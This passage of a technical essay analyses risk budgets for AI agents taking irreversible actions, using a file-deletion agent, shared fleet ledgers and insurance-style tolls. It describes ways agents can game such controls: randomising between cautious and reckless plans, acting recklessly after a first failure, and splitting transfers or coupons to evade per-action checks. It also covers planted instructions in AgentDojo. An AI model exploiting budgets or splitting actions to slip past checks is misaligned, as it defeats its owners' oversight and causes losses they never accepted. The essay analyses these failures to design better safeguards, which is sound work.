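Marques Barbosa and Löfberg reallocate risk at every step, which can make an acceptable plan easier to find by moving unused risk to where the vehicle needs it. This doesn't guarantee that such a plan exists, and they state that they did not address recursive feasibility, which is whether having an acceptable plan at one step ensures there will be one at the next. Their 15% limit applies to each ten-step plan, so it doesn't cap the total risk of a longer journey.

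### Acting without an acceptable option

The three approaches behave very differently when every option is too dangerous. Suppose the deletion agent has a doubtful file and the archive is nearly full, so deletion carries a 2% risk and archiving 1.5%. The owner wants each action's risk to be at most 1% and the whole run's risk to be at most 10%. As before, the base policy deletes 90% of the time:

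| Approach | Response | Risk of this action |
|---|---|---|
| Soft suppression, exponent 1 | deletes 90% of the time | 1.95% |
| Soft suppression, exponent 218 | deletes 75% of the time | 1.87% |
| 1% threshold without a fallback | blocks both options | depends on whether waiting is safe |
| 1% threshold with the safest action as fallback | archives | 1.5% |
| Planner with a 10% budget for the run | reports before starting that no plan exists | none, if the run does not start |

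Soft suppression still acts in this case and gives no warning. An exponent of 218 reduced doubtful deletions to about 10% when archiving was safe, but here it reduces them only to 75%, because the formula depends only on the options' relative safety. Soft suppression can still be useful for a system that has to act and has no better policy. A designer who wants a warning needs to add a separate check on the risk of the safest action.

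A threshold detects the problem, but the agent then needs a fallback or a safe way to wait. A shield that falls back on the safest action should record that the action's risk exceeded the limit. A relative shield, which compares each risk with the lowest one available, may not detect the problem. At a strictness of 0.5, it would allow any risk up to 3% here, so the policy could choose either option.

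The planner's warning is the most useful kind because it comes before the first irreversible action and includes the lowest achievable risk, 31.8%. The owner can then judge whether the job is still worth doing. Learning halfway through a run that no plan exists is much less helpful, especially if the system is a spacecraft that is already descending. When no plan exists, the algorithm of Ono and colleagues returns only "Infeasible", although its check has already found the policy with the lowest summed risk. A planner for a system that cannot stop should return that policy with the warning.

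## Does a risk budget license deliberate harm?

A 10% risk limit rules out every plan above 10%, but it gives no reason to prefer a 2% risk to a 9% one. A planner that maximises gain will accept any extra risk within the limit for even the smallest extra gain. In the Mars landing, loosening the limit from 0.1% to 1% led the planner to take about 60 times as much risk to shorten the rover's expected drive by 7 metres, which few mission teams would knowingly do.

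Critics are right that an optimiser treats a tolerated probability of failure as an allowance to use up. A defender can reply that the planner's results also showed the trade-off, so the team could choose the stricter limit. That reply works when people compare several limits before the run, but less well when an agent receives one budget and then meets requests nobody foresaw. Suppose the deletion agent reaches its last request with 2% of its budget left, the file is doubtful, and deleting it would gain only 0.01. The agent deletes it, because any unused budget would be worth nothing afterwards.

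The owner can correct this by setting a minimum penalty for failure alongside the limit. If each failure counts as a loss of at least 20, an action with a 2% risk must gain at least 0.4. The agent then archives the last file, while the original plan of 81 deletions, each worth 1, stays the same.

### After the first failure

A more serious objection is that the best policy under a joint chance constraint sometimes makes a run fail on purpose. Schmid and colleagues found this in their own method. Once a run has failed, no later choice can make it count as safe again, so the controller only minimises cost from then on.

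In one test, a simulated vehicle had to stay out of a forbidden area with 90% probability. When random disturbances pushed it in, the optimal policy kept driving through the area because that scored better on its objective. A policy penalized for every step inside left as fast as it could. The two policies were equally likely to stay out altogether. Similarly, in the fishery, the optimal policy tries to catch whatever is left once a collapse looks likely.

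Schmid and colleagues compare this with a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent early in training pursues short-term rewards and damages its long-term results. More training fixes that problem, but better optimisation won't remove the violation here, because the violation is part of the optimal policy.

The deletion agent would behave the same way if it learned immediately whether a deletion had destroyed a needed file. It would make its 81 planned deletions and, if any failed, delete the other 19 doubtful files. The chance of at least one failure would still be 9.5%, and the average gain would rise from 81 to 82.8, but the expected number of needed files destroyed would rise from 0.100 to 0.136.

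Carrying on after a failure is sometimes reasonable. If a batch of medicine is already contaminated, the laboratory has no reason to keep paying for sterile handling of that batch. Schmid and colleagues say their formulation suits tasks that restart repeatedly from the same state and in which the constraint becomes redundant once it is violated. A folder of files doesn't fit that description, because losing one contract doesn't make the others worthless.

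### Lotteries between a cautious and a reckless plan

The best policy may also be a lottery between a cautious plan and a reckless one, like the mixture in the previous section, with the agent drawing once before the run starts. Schmid and Fochesato (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, call this a mixed policy. They note that no other policy does better than the best mixed policy, even one that chooses at random at every step and remembers the whole history.

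Let R₁ be the risk of the cautious plan, R₂ the risk of the reckless one and Δ the limit. The lottery uses the whole budget if it picks the reckless plan with probability

q = (Δ − R₁) / (R₂ − R₁)

With the 80 routine deletions (7.69% risk) as the cautious plan and all 100 deletions (38.37%) as the reckless one, this gives

q = (10 − 7.69) / (38.37 − 7.69) ≈ 7.5%

The lottery gains 81.5 on average, half a deletion more than the best fixed plan.

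About half of this advantage comes from using the leftover budget. A milder lottery between 81 and 82 deletions would also use the full 10%, and would gain 81.26 on average. The rest comes from the way risks combine. The first doubtful deletion adds 1.85 percentage points to the whole-run risk, but the twentieth adds only 1.26, because an earlier deletion may already have failed and a run with two failures counts the same under the constraint as a run with one. All 20 doubtful deletions together add 30.7 points, instead of the 36.9 they would add if each added as much as the first. An optimiser therefore gains by concentrating risk in a few very dangerous runs.

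The effect is much larger in longer jobs. With 1,000 requests and a 10% limit, the best fixed plan made 105 deletions. A lottery can instead archive everything with probability 81.8% and delete all 800 routine files with probability 18.2%. Deleting all 800 has a 55.1% chance of failure, so the overall risk is 0.182 × 55.1% ≈ 10%, and the average gain is 145. The lottery meets the owner's 10% limit overall, even though nearly one run in five carries a 55% risk.

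### Banning lotteries

Three plans for the original 100 requests show what each remedy would have to rule out:

| Plan | Average deletions | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures | Average failures in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan of 81 deletions | 81.0 | 9.5% | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Lottery | 81.5 | 10.0% | 0.110 | 1.10 |
| 81 deletions, then all the rest after a failure | 82.8 | 9.5% | 0.136 | 1.36 |

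The most direct remedy is to require a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation. McMahan (2024) argues in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that such policies are predictable, easy to implement and good for coordinating several agents, and contrasts them with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) names medical decision-making as a field where people prefer a deterministic policy even if a randomised one scores better. In some of its test problems, requiring a deterministic policy made performance substantially worse.

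A ban also makes planning harder. If the files differ in gain and risk, choosing which ones to delete becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. With a cap on expected cost, the best randomised policy can be computed efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. McMahan's algorithm gets as close to the best deterministic policy as the designer wants, in polynomial time. It pairs each state with the reward the agent must still earn, then looks for the lowest-cost way to earn it. The method works for caps on expected cost and for limits that every run must respect. It doesn't work for chance constraints on accumulated cost, for which even approximate solutions are provably hard to compute.

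The amount of data needed is less of an obstacle. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study how many observations a learner needs to find a good deterministic policy without knowing the transition probabilities. They prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. One part of the bound grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the safety margin of the policy used for comparison, so halving the margin quadruples that part. Their result assumes the learner already has a solver for the hard planning problem.

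Banning lotteries doesn't stop an agent from carrying on after a failure, because a deterministic policy can do that too. In Lu and Yi's method, for example, the policy takes the remaining budget as input. Once the budget is used up, that input stays at −1, and the constraint no longer limits what the policy does. A ban also doesn't stop an agent from using randomness in its surroundings. A rule such as "delete everything if the first file's size ends in certain digits" is deterministic, but it has the same effect as a lottery.

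### Charging for every failure

An owner can instead cap the expected number of failures at 0.1. Expected failures add up, so 20 doubtful deletions use 20 times as much of the budget as one, and the bulk discount disappears. The fixed plan in the table just meets this cap, and the other two exceed it. In the job with 1,000 requests, the cap allows the agent 100 deletions, compared with 105 under the exact limit and 145 with the lottery.

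The charge should apply once per failure, when the failure happens. In the fishery, charging for every step spent in failure led the planner to crash the stock on purpose at the end of the run.

This remedy does nothing when only one failure is possible. A fish stock can collapse only once, so after that, counting collapses gives the controller no reason to spare the remaining fish. To protect them, the owner would have to penalize the amount of fish lost.

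### Limits that hold from every state

The limit can also apply again from every state the agent reaches, including states after a failure, so that the probability of a new failure from each state must be at most Δ. This rules out the lottery, because once the agent has drawn the reckless plan, its remaining risk is 38.4%. If the agent makes all 81 planned deletions and then finds that one has failed, it can delete at most five more doubtful files, at a risk of 9.6%, instead of all 19.

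With this rule, the probability of two or more failures is at most Δ², the probability of three or more is at most Δ³, and so on. The expected number of failures is therefore at most

Δ + Δ² + Δ³ + … = Δ / (1 − Δ)

With a 10% limit, this comes to 0.111.

However, good plans may fail the test because of bad luck along the way. A rule requiring a 95% chance of success from every position would reject the mission in the previous section, because one unlucky position left it with only 60%. Vulcan's separate test of each history has a similar drawback, and Ayton and Williams put the loss at a few percent on average compared with the best policies.

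A stricter version sets a limit that every run must respect at every moment. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under such a limit, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomized one. Finding the best policy is still NP-complete, even with a single state and two actions.

For the deletion agent, this version works well if the limit applies to the sum of the deletions' failure probabilities instead of to actual failures. The agent then makes 81 deletions every time. It has no reason to draw lots, and a failure doesn't free it from the limit. It makes between 0.5 and 1.8 fewer deletions than the other plans in the table, which seems a small loss when the actions are irreversible and each further failure adds harm.

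### Limiting severity

Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share of runs, also distinguishes the three plans. If each destroyed file counts as one unit of loss, the fixed plan averages exactly 1.00 in the worst 10% of runs, and the other two plans average more. A limit of 1.00 would therefore allow only the fixed plan.

In this example, the limit on severity adds nothing to a cap on the expected number of failures. No plan in the table fails in more than 10% of its runs, so the worst 10% contains every failure, and the average loss over those runs is the expected number of failures divided by 0.1. The severity limit is more useful when losses differ in size. If a destroyed contract counted as 50 and a destroyed draft as 1, a controller that had already lost a draft would still have a strong reason to protect the contract.

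### When an empty budget ends the run

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, describe another way a budget can encourage recklessness. Their budget is a resource such as money or a customer's patience, not a probability. Gains add to it, losses reduce it, and the run ends when it reaches zero. An agent with b units left can't lose more than b, so any further loss falls on somebody else, which they call limited liability.

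Their example is an assistant with 10 units of a user's patience and one reply left:

| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average as the agent experiences it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the agent chooses the extreme one because it can lose only 10 units either way and the extreme answer is less likely to go wrong.

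Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent becomes risk-seeking in this sense when it has little budget left and is close enough to the end of its run. If it has little budget left but a long run ahead, it becomes cautious, because using up the budget would forfeit many future rewards. If it has a large budget, it takes the action with the highest average reward.

Raising the penalty for the worst result from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, because the agent's own loss would still be 10. The designer can instead reward a result that only the safe reply produces, but some tasks have no such result. Making the agent plan for a longer run also helps.

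They also gave five language models a similar choice. Each model started with $1 and in each round could take a certain $1 or toss a coin to win or lose $10. The game ended if the money ran out. In a three-round game, tossing the coin first gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the certain dollar first. The three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) all chose the coin when encouraged to think for as long as needed. They took the certain dollar when told to answer quickly, or when the game had ten rounds. The two models without extended reasoning always took the certain dollar. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as an illustration, not as statistical evidence.

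A limit on the probability of failure doesn't create this incentive by itself. When the deletion agent has used up its risk budget, it continues archiving, and a shield checks the risk of each deletion before the agent acts. The incentive could appear in a system that subtracts losses from the budget only after they happen and stops the agent when the budget runs out. The agent's last action could then do far more damage than the remaining budget covers, with no extra penalty. Checking each action in advance avoids this if the risk estimates are sound.

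### Two permitted acts that are forbidden together

Moral philosophers have a closely related dispute about rules that forbid an act, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever the benefits. Jackson and Smith (2006) asked in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* how such a rule should work when nobody is certain that an act falls under it. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and may or may not be doing so on purpose. The only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier.

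A rule against killing innocent people would forbid shooting in almost every case if any chance of innocence ruled it out, and would almost never apply if only certainty of innocence did. The natural compromise is a threshold. Suppose it is 5%, and two skiers threaten two different groups. Each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The threshold permits shooting either one, whether or not the other is shot, but shooting both carries a 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which exceeds the threshold. The deletion agent's 1% cap has the same problem, since it permits each routine deletion even when their combined risk exceeds 1%.

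A risk budget solves this by making the risk allowed for the second act depend on the first. Huemer (2010) considers this reply in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* and rejects it. If a court system convicted people only when the chance of innocence was below 0.005%, a thousandth of a 5% threshold, a million convictions at that level would still punish about 50 innocent people. A limit on the whole sequence would therefore forbid almost any large court system. If the limit covers only each juror's own decisions, the standard of proof depends on the juror's past. A juror who has already voted for a conviction with a 4% chance of error might need 99% certainty next time, while a new juror needs only 95%.

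These objections are strong against an absolute moral rule but weaker against a risk budget, because the budget's owner can choose a higher limit for a longer job. The second objection still applies to the deletion agent, which treats one doubtful file differently from 19 identical ones.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold differently. They argue that the puzzle disappears if the rule depends on what each individual can object to. Each skier faces only a 4% chance of wrongful death, so neither can object that the threshold has been crossed, and shooting both is permissible.

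Huemer answers with another lottery. Suppose the limit is 10% per person and a soldier can end a war in two ways. The soldier can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or let a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids the shooting but permits destroying the city, because nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk. Choosing the victims at random keeps each person's risk within the limit even though the harm is certain, which is a good reason not to rely on individual limits alone.

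Another defence appeals to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intending harm is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect. On this defence, the violation is only a side effect when a vehicle crosses a forbidden area to save fuel. Huemer imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy and offers a similar excuse, that the plan would have worked as well if everybody there had been a combatant. Huemer expects supporters of the doctrine to reject this excuse because the pilot intentionally harmed people who were very probably innocent. They would then have to say how probable innocence must be, which brings back the original problem.

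Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend today but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise counts as better than any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one as worse than any ordinary disappointment. Helping then dominates going to the game exactly when the probability that you promised is at least 50%. This threshold is principled but far above the limits engineers use for unrecoverable harm. Tarsney also offers an answer to the problem of combined acts, which he calls intuitively imperfect.

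Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute rules. If a certain wrong has a large but finite weight W, a probability p of committing it has weight p × W. Two 4% risks then weigh twice as much as one, and there is no threshold to cross. This is the fixed penalty from the first section, and it has the same weakness, since enough benefit can justify any level of risk. An owner who wants a firm limit can combine a penalty for each failure with a cap on risk over the whole run. The puzzle then arises only for actions worth taking despite the penalty.

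## Should the budget belong to the action, the agent or the fleet?

Suppose a company runs ten copies of the deletion agent, each with its own 10% budget. If every copy uses its full budget and the failures are independent, the company has a 65% chance of losing at least one needed file, the same as if it had renewed one agent's budget ten times. Every copy stays within its limit, but the company bears all the losses and has no limit on its total risk.

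Separate limits can keep a group within its overall limit if they add up to no more than that limit. Ono and Williams (2009) get this result in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* by applying Boole's inequality to agents instead of steps. With a company-wide limit of 10%, each of the ten copies could have 1%, which allows ten routine deletions but never a doubtful one. If only one copy has work that day, it has to stop after ten deletions while 90% of the company's budget goes unused.

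Ono and Williams divide the risk according to need. In their example, a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fight a forest fire, and losing either one ends the mission. Flying low is risky but helps the tanker more, so the tanker should take most of the risk. Their algorithm searches for the right penalty on risk, as the Mars landing planner did, but each aircraft finds its own best plan under the current penalty. With eight agents, this took 38 seconds, compared with 319 for a single central planner. The agents agree on the division before they start, though, so it can't respond to unexpected events.

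### A shared ledger

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose a shared budget that a whole fleet of agents draws on. In their example, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, and can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a trading day. When a supplier's price alert leads all the agents to buy at once, every order passes its own check, but together the orders commit the company to far more than it can tolerate.

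The account belongs to the runtime, the software that carries out the agents' tool calls. An order goes through five steps:

1. The agent proposes the order. The runtime works out what type of action it is from the tool and the request, and ignores any label the agent supplies. If it can't identify the type, it assumes the most expensive one that fits.
2. A pricing service sets the charge, which is a high quantile of the loss that would remain after any refund, cancellation or other recovery.
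3. The runtime checks three ledgers, belonging to the agent, to the workflow it is part of and to the company. In each one, the charges already reserved or confirmed plus the new charge must fit within the budget.
4. If all three have room, the runtime reserves the charge in all of them at once, so two agents can't spend the same money. If any of them is too full, it denies the order or refers it to a person.
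5. The runtime confirms the charge when the order goes through, or releases it if the order falls through or is successfully reversed.

This budget is an amount of money at a confidence level, whereas the deletion agent's budget is a probability. The runtime guarantees only that total charges do not exceed the budget. Whether real losses also stay within it depends on the prices.

### Fifty buyers and one price alert

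Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation with 1,000 time steps. For 50 of those steps, the alert makes every agent 100 times as likely to propose an order. The agents make about 125 proposals on average during this burst and 24 in the other 950 steps. A typical order is worth about $15,000, and the company can recover 75% of an order's value on average. The runtime charges 52% of the value because the unrecovered share is below 52% in 95% of cases.

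With only a cap on each order and a limit on each agent's rate of ordering, the company's losses exceeded its $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the limit and settled near 0.48 of it, because each order reserves 52% of its value but loses only 25% on average, and 0.25 / 0.52 ≈ 0.48.

The per-agent caps were safe with ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. A careful owner would have lowered each agent's cap as the fleet grew, but here the caps stayed the same, so 200 agents lost twenty times as much as ten.

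However, equal shares would have worked badly here. Each of the 50 agents would get $5,000, but a typical $15,000 order needs a charge of $7,800, so most orders would fail even on a quiet day. The shared budget avoids this because only some of the agents buy anything on a given day.

The shared budget also held up against an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. The local limits let the whole amount through, but the shared budget stopped it at $459,000, however finely the attacker divided it, because the charge depends on the money at stake and not on the number of transfers. A circuit breaker that halted the fleet once losses reached the limit worked less well. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit if the breaker detected them instantly, and at 2.2 times if it detected them 50 steps late.

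### Useful work that a full ledger blocks

The shared budget allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders in the burst. Once the burst had used up the budget, later orders, even routine ones, had to wait until the next period. An attacker can cause the same stoppage with a transfer like the $459,000 one above, which carries charges of about $239,000, nearly the entire budget.

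Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried several remedies. Capping each agent or other spender at 5% of the budget cut the attacker's transfer to $200,000. When one workflow misbehaved, the others completed only 48% of their orders, but a separate cap on each workflow raised this to 89%. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the orders after the burst. That added $75,000 of exposure, which the system records separately as approved risk. This arrangement is sensible as long as approvals stay limited, because an unlimited right to approve exceptions would remove the budget.

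Renewing the budget each period brings back the problem of long runs. An attacker who spread a campaign over three periods got 72% of it through.

### When the charges are wrong

The results above assume correct charges. When the researchers changed that assumption or enlarged the budget, the company often exceeded its limit:

| Change to the simulation | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
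| Every charge halved | 32% |
| Budget doubled | 33% |
| Alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Same, but charges rise five steps into the burst | 39% |
| Attackers pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |

The second and third rows are nearly equal because halving the charges and doubling the budget allow the same orders. Losses then average about 0.96 of the limit, so ordinary variation pushes a third of the runs over it.

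The fourth row is more worrying. Charging 52% of each order is cautious if recoveries are independent, because good and bad outcomes average out across many orders. If one event spoils all the recoveries, the average loss is 75% of an order's value, or 1.44 times the charge. By a rough calculation, the company then exceeds its limit whenever burst orders fill more than about 54% of the ledger. Raising charges during the burst helped only if it happened almost immediately, and a delay of ten steps was as bad as not raising them at all.

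Charging too much is safer but can make the agents useless. When charges were four times too high, the agents completed only 5% of proposed purchases by value. Setting accurate charges for different types of action is therefore worth some effort. In a test that mixed refundable and final payments, accurate charges allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value.

A quantile also handles rare failures badly. Suppose a destroyed file costs $10,000 and a doubtful deletion has a 2% chance of destroying one. The loss is zero in 98% of cases, so the 95% quantile is zero, and the ledger would charge nothing and let the agents delete every doubtful file. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, would charge 0.02 × $10,000 / 0.05 = $4,000 for a doubtful deletion and $200 for a routine one. A $20,000 budget would then cover 100 routine deletions, just as a 10%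 budget for summed probabilities does. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say their design doesn't depend on value-at-risk, and conditional value-at-risk looks clearly better for irreversible actions with small risks.

### Why agents fail together

As discussed earlier, overlapping failures make a run with at least one failure less likely. But when a fleet's budget is in money, overlap can be worse overall because it makes very large losses more likely. Suppose 50 agents each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000. If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one is 39.5%, but large totals are very unlikely. If all the losses share one cause, that chance falls to 1%, but the company loses $500,000 when it happens. The shared-cause fleet therefore does better under a limit on the probability of any failure, but worse under a limit on the worst losses.

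To see whether real agents act together, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. τ-bench consists of customer-service tasks, and in AgentDojo attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. In τ-bench, the task largely determined which outside action an agent took, such as a refund or an update. In AgentDojo, a single planted instruction produced the same outside action in 84% of the runs that encountered it, on average across 35 such instructions, and the lowest rate for any of them was 48%.

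The researchers treated these separate test runs as if they were fleets. The runs are good evidence that one message can make many agents do the same thing, which a shared budget handles well if its charges are right. They don't show that the resulting losses become harder to recover at the same time, which made the budget fail in the simulation.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied similar behaviour in financial trading. They split each model's trades into a response to mispricing and a remainder. If N agents have remainders with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

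(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Across seven language models and 64 scenarios, the variance for one model was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. More capable models had more similar remainders, even when they came from different companies. This trend is suggestive at best, because it is based on 21 pairs among only seven models.

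Acting alike helped when the agents' information was correct. In a simulated market, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value. But when every agent read the same false commentary, which put the true value 25–30% too low, a market made up entirely of language models had pricing errors five to seven times the baseline.

Agents that share a resource may also fail to limit their own use of it. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), four agents chose independently whether to use a resource with room for two. Groups of larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and groups of smaller models 53.8%, compared with 31.25% if each agent had decided by coin flip. The runs differed in other ways too, so model size may not explain the difference between the larger and smaller models.

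Dependence also weakens the common safeguard of having agents check one another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three agents that sorted cases together, in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would have been if the agents had erred independently. More than half of the errors occurred when the agents agreed, so agreement is weak evidence that an irreversible action is safe.

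### Pricing an action against a safe default

Insurance offers another way to set the charge. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, compares each action with a safe alternative that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The charge, or toll, is

toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

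where ρ now stands for a risk measure that gives extra weight to large losses. The system never pays out for negative tolls. Fixing the alternative in advance matters because an operator could otherwise make a dangerous action look cheap by comparing it with something almost as bad.

Chen's reference measure is (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γL)], where L is the loss and γ sets how cautious the measure is. The doubtful deletion has a 2% chance of a $10,000 loss, so with γ = 1/10,000 the toll is 10,000 × ln(1 + 0.02 × (e − 1)) ≈ $338. The expected loss is $200, and the toll under the 95% quantile was $0.

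The system estimates a cautious upper bound on each toll and allows an action only if that bound fits within the remaining budget. It then subtracts the bound from the budget. If all the bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ, the true tolls add up to no more than the budget with at least that probability.

Chen also proves that splitting an action does not reduce the total charge, provided the parts fall within one "boundary", such as one company's payments in one currency over one week. Let E be the total exposure so far and Φ(E) the charge for that total. An action that adds e is then charged Φ(E + e) − Φ(E). When these charges are summed over a series of actions, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the charge for the final total minus the charge for the starting total.

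*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) shows how splitting a payment can get around a check on each action. In one test, a $500 refund required a reserve of 675 units, which exceeded the budget of 500. Ten $50 coupons gave away the same amount without requiring any reserve, because each was below the limit for small payments. Chen fixed this by requiring 1.5 units of reserve for every dollar of the combined total above $50. That rule alone would still let seven coupons through before the budget ran out, so the system also calculates the reserve for the whole bundle before it issues the first coupon.

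The proof doesn't cover splitting across boundaries. If each customer has a separate boundary, one person with ten accounts could still collect ten free coupons unless a rule treats accounts under common control as one. A company that gave each agent its own boundary would have the same problem, which is a strong reason to draw boundaries around whoever bears the loss.

Chen's system also has a second budget, which limits the probability that reserves turn out too small. Each reserve may be too small with probability αₜ, and these probabilities must add up to no more than α. By Boole's inequality, total losses then stay within total reserves throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α. If α = 5% is split equally over 100 actions, each reserve must be sufficient with 99.95% confidence. Under the purchasing simulation's usual model of recovery, this would raise the charge from 52% to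 about 79% of an order's value and allow about a third fewer purchases. The higher charge would also exceed the 75% average loss that followed the damaging alert, but the formal guarantee would still hold only if the pricing system had information about the alert.

The ledger in this approach can serve several agents that share a boundary and prevents them from using the same reserve twice, although Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe the approach as control over a single agent's run. Chen's experiments don't test a fleet, because every run had its own budget.

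In those experiments, the budget needed to release half of the agents' weighted authority ranged from 289 units for refunds to 6,457 for database changes. The difference reflects how irreversible the actions were, since deleting a database table alone needed a reserve of about 6,400. When Chen replayed 360 recorded runs with a budget of 6,250, no destructive action went through. With a budget of 6,500, 53% of the runs included one, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947, compared with about $1,075 without control. For a single very large action, the budget behaves much like a fixed threshold, so an owner who sets it high enough to allow one table deletion gets little protection against a mistaken deletion.

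### Scores and human approval

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a simpler budget for military agents. Every tool call gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (fully irreversible, such as authorising the release of a weapon). The agent adds up its scores and pauses for human approval when the total reaches a limit the commander has set. It must also show the commander its planned tool calls and their projected total.

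Sahoo adds a limit for the group because many small individual totals can add up to a large irreversible effect. In a worked example, eight surveillance drones can each use up to 5 points, but only 25 together. The group reaches its limit when the drones average about 3.1 points each. This lets a busy drone use more than an equal share without allowing the group 40 points, the sum of the individual limits.

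The scores don't require loss estimates, which may be impossible to obtain in a conflict. But they measure irreversibility, not harm, so deleting a duplicate could use as many points as deleting the only copy. The pause also comes after the total reaches the limit, so a drone at 4.9 points could take one more fully irreversible action and end at 5.9. Sahoo illustrates the system with a scenario but doesn't test it.

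Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that simply adding up risk charges suits a few closely supervised agents better than a dense fleet. However, their own ledger also adds up its charges, and it failed for that reason when agents responded to a shared trigger. The more important difference is whether human approval is practical. A commander can consider a handful of requests from eight drones, but nobody can judge hundreds of purchases in the minutes after a price alert.

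### The case for local limits

A local limit needs no central ledger, so agents don't compete for access to one, and no single fault can stop them all. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites rescue operations and military campaigns, where agents may be unable to communicate, and power grids, where decisions must be immediate.

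Bookkeeping time is a weak objection to a shared ledger. On one machine, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger took 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a charge, though it kept everything in memory and would have lost its records in a crash. A reliable ledger has to save each change and keep several machines in agreement. If the agents lose contact with it, they must either stop work or risk exceeding the budget. A mistake in a central list of how much to charge for each action also affects every agent at once.

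Fixed shares avoid these problems but can leave much of the budget unused. De Nijs and colleagues instead give each agent a plan whose use of the resource varies with what happens to it. They keep the expected total far enough below the limit that an overshoot is unlikely. If 100 agents each use at most one unit and the limit is 50, their formula lowers the planned average to

50 − √(100 × ln(1/0.05) / 2) ≈ 37.8

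for at most a 5% chance of overshoot. No communication is necessary during the run. The calculation assumes that the agents' demands are independent, though, and it would fail badly if one alert sent all 100 to the resource at once.

Other designs coordinate agents only when necessary. In *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (De Nijs and Stuckey, 2020), agents follow their own plans and replan only when the risk of breaking the shared limit becomes too high. *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (2019) suggests keeping fixed shares as a backup in case communication fails.

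The company could combine the two by giving each of the ten deletion agents 0.5% of its own and keeping the other 5% in a shared pool. A busy agent could make up to 55 routine deletions, compared with 10 under equal shares. The pool could also cover a doubtful deletion. If the pool became unreachable, each agent could still make up to five routine deletions from its own share. The total risk would stay within 10% in either case, as long as agents never get fresh shares when they restart.

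## Can the probabilities and the limit be trusted?

Every total so far assumes that the agent knows its risks exactly, at 0.1% for a routine deletion and 2% for a doubtful one. In practice, somebody has to estimate these figures, and all the approaches depend on those estimates. Somebody also has to choose the 10% limit.

### Testing for rare failures

A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below p once

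(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 149 trials for a risk of 2%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and 29,956 for 0.01%. Dividing 3 by the risk gives nearly the same numbers.

Many actions that are safe enough would still fail this test. An action with a true risk of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, an action needs a true risk of about 0.0017%, a sixtieth of the limit.

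The test is dangerous when the actions are irreversible. If each routine deletion has a 0.1% chance of destroying a needed file, 2,995 trial deletions have a 95% chance of destroying at least one, and destroy three on average. The summed risk of the test is about thirty times the owner's 10% budget.

The owner can avoid this by moving files to a hidden folder for a few months and counting how many people ask for them back. This works for files people need soon, but a contract that nobody needs until a lawsuit six years later would wrongly count as a safe deletion. Simulated trials are harmless too, but they contain only the failures the programmer thought of.

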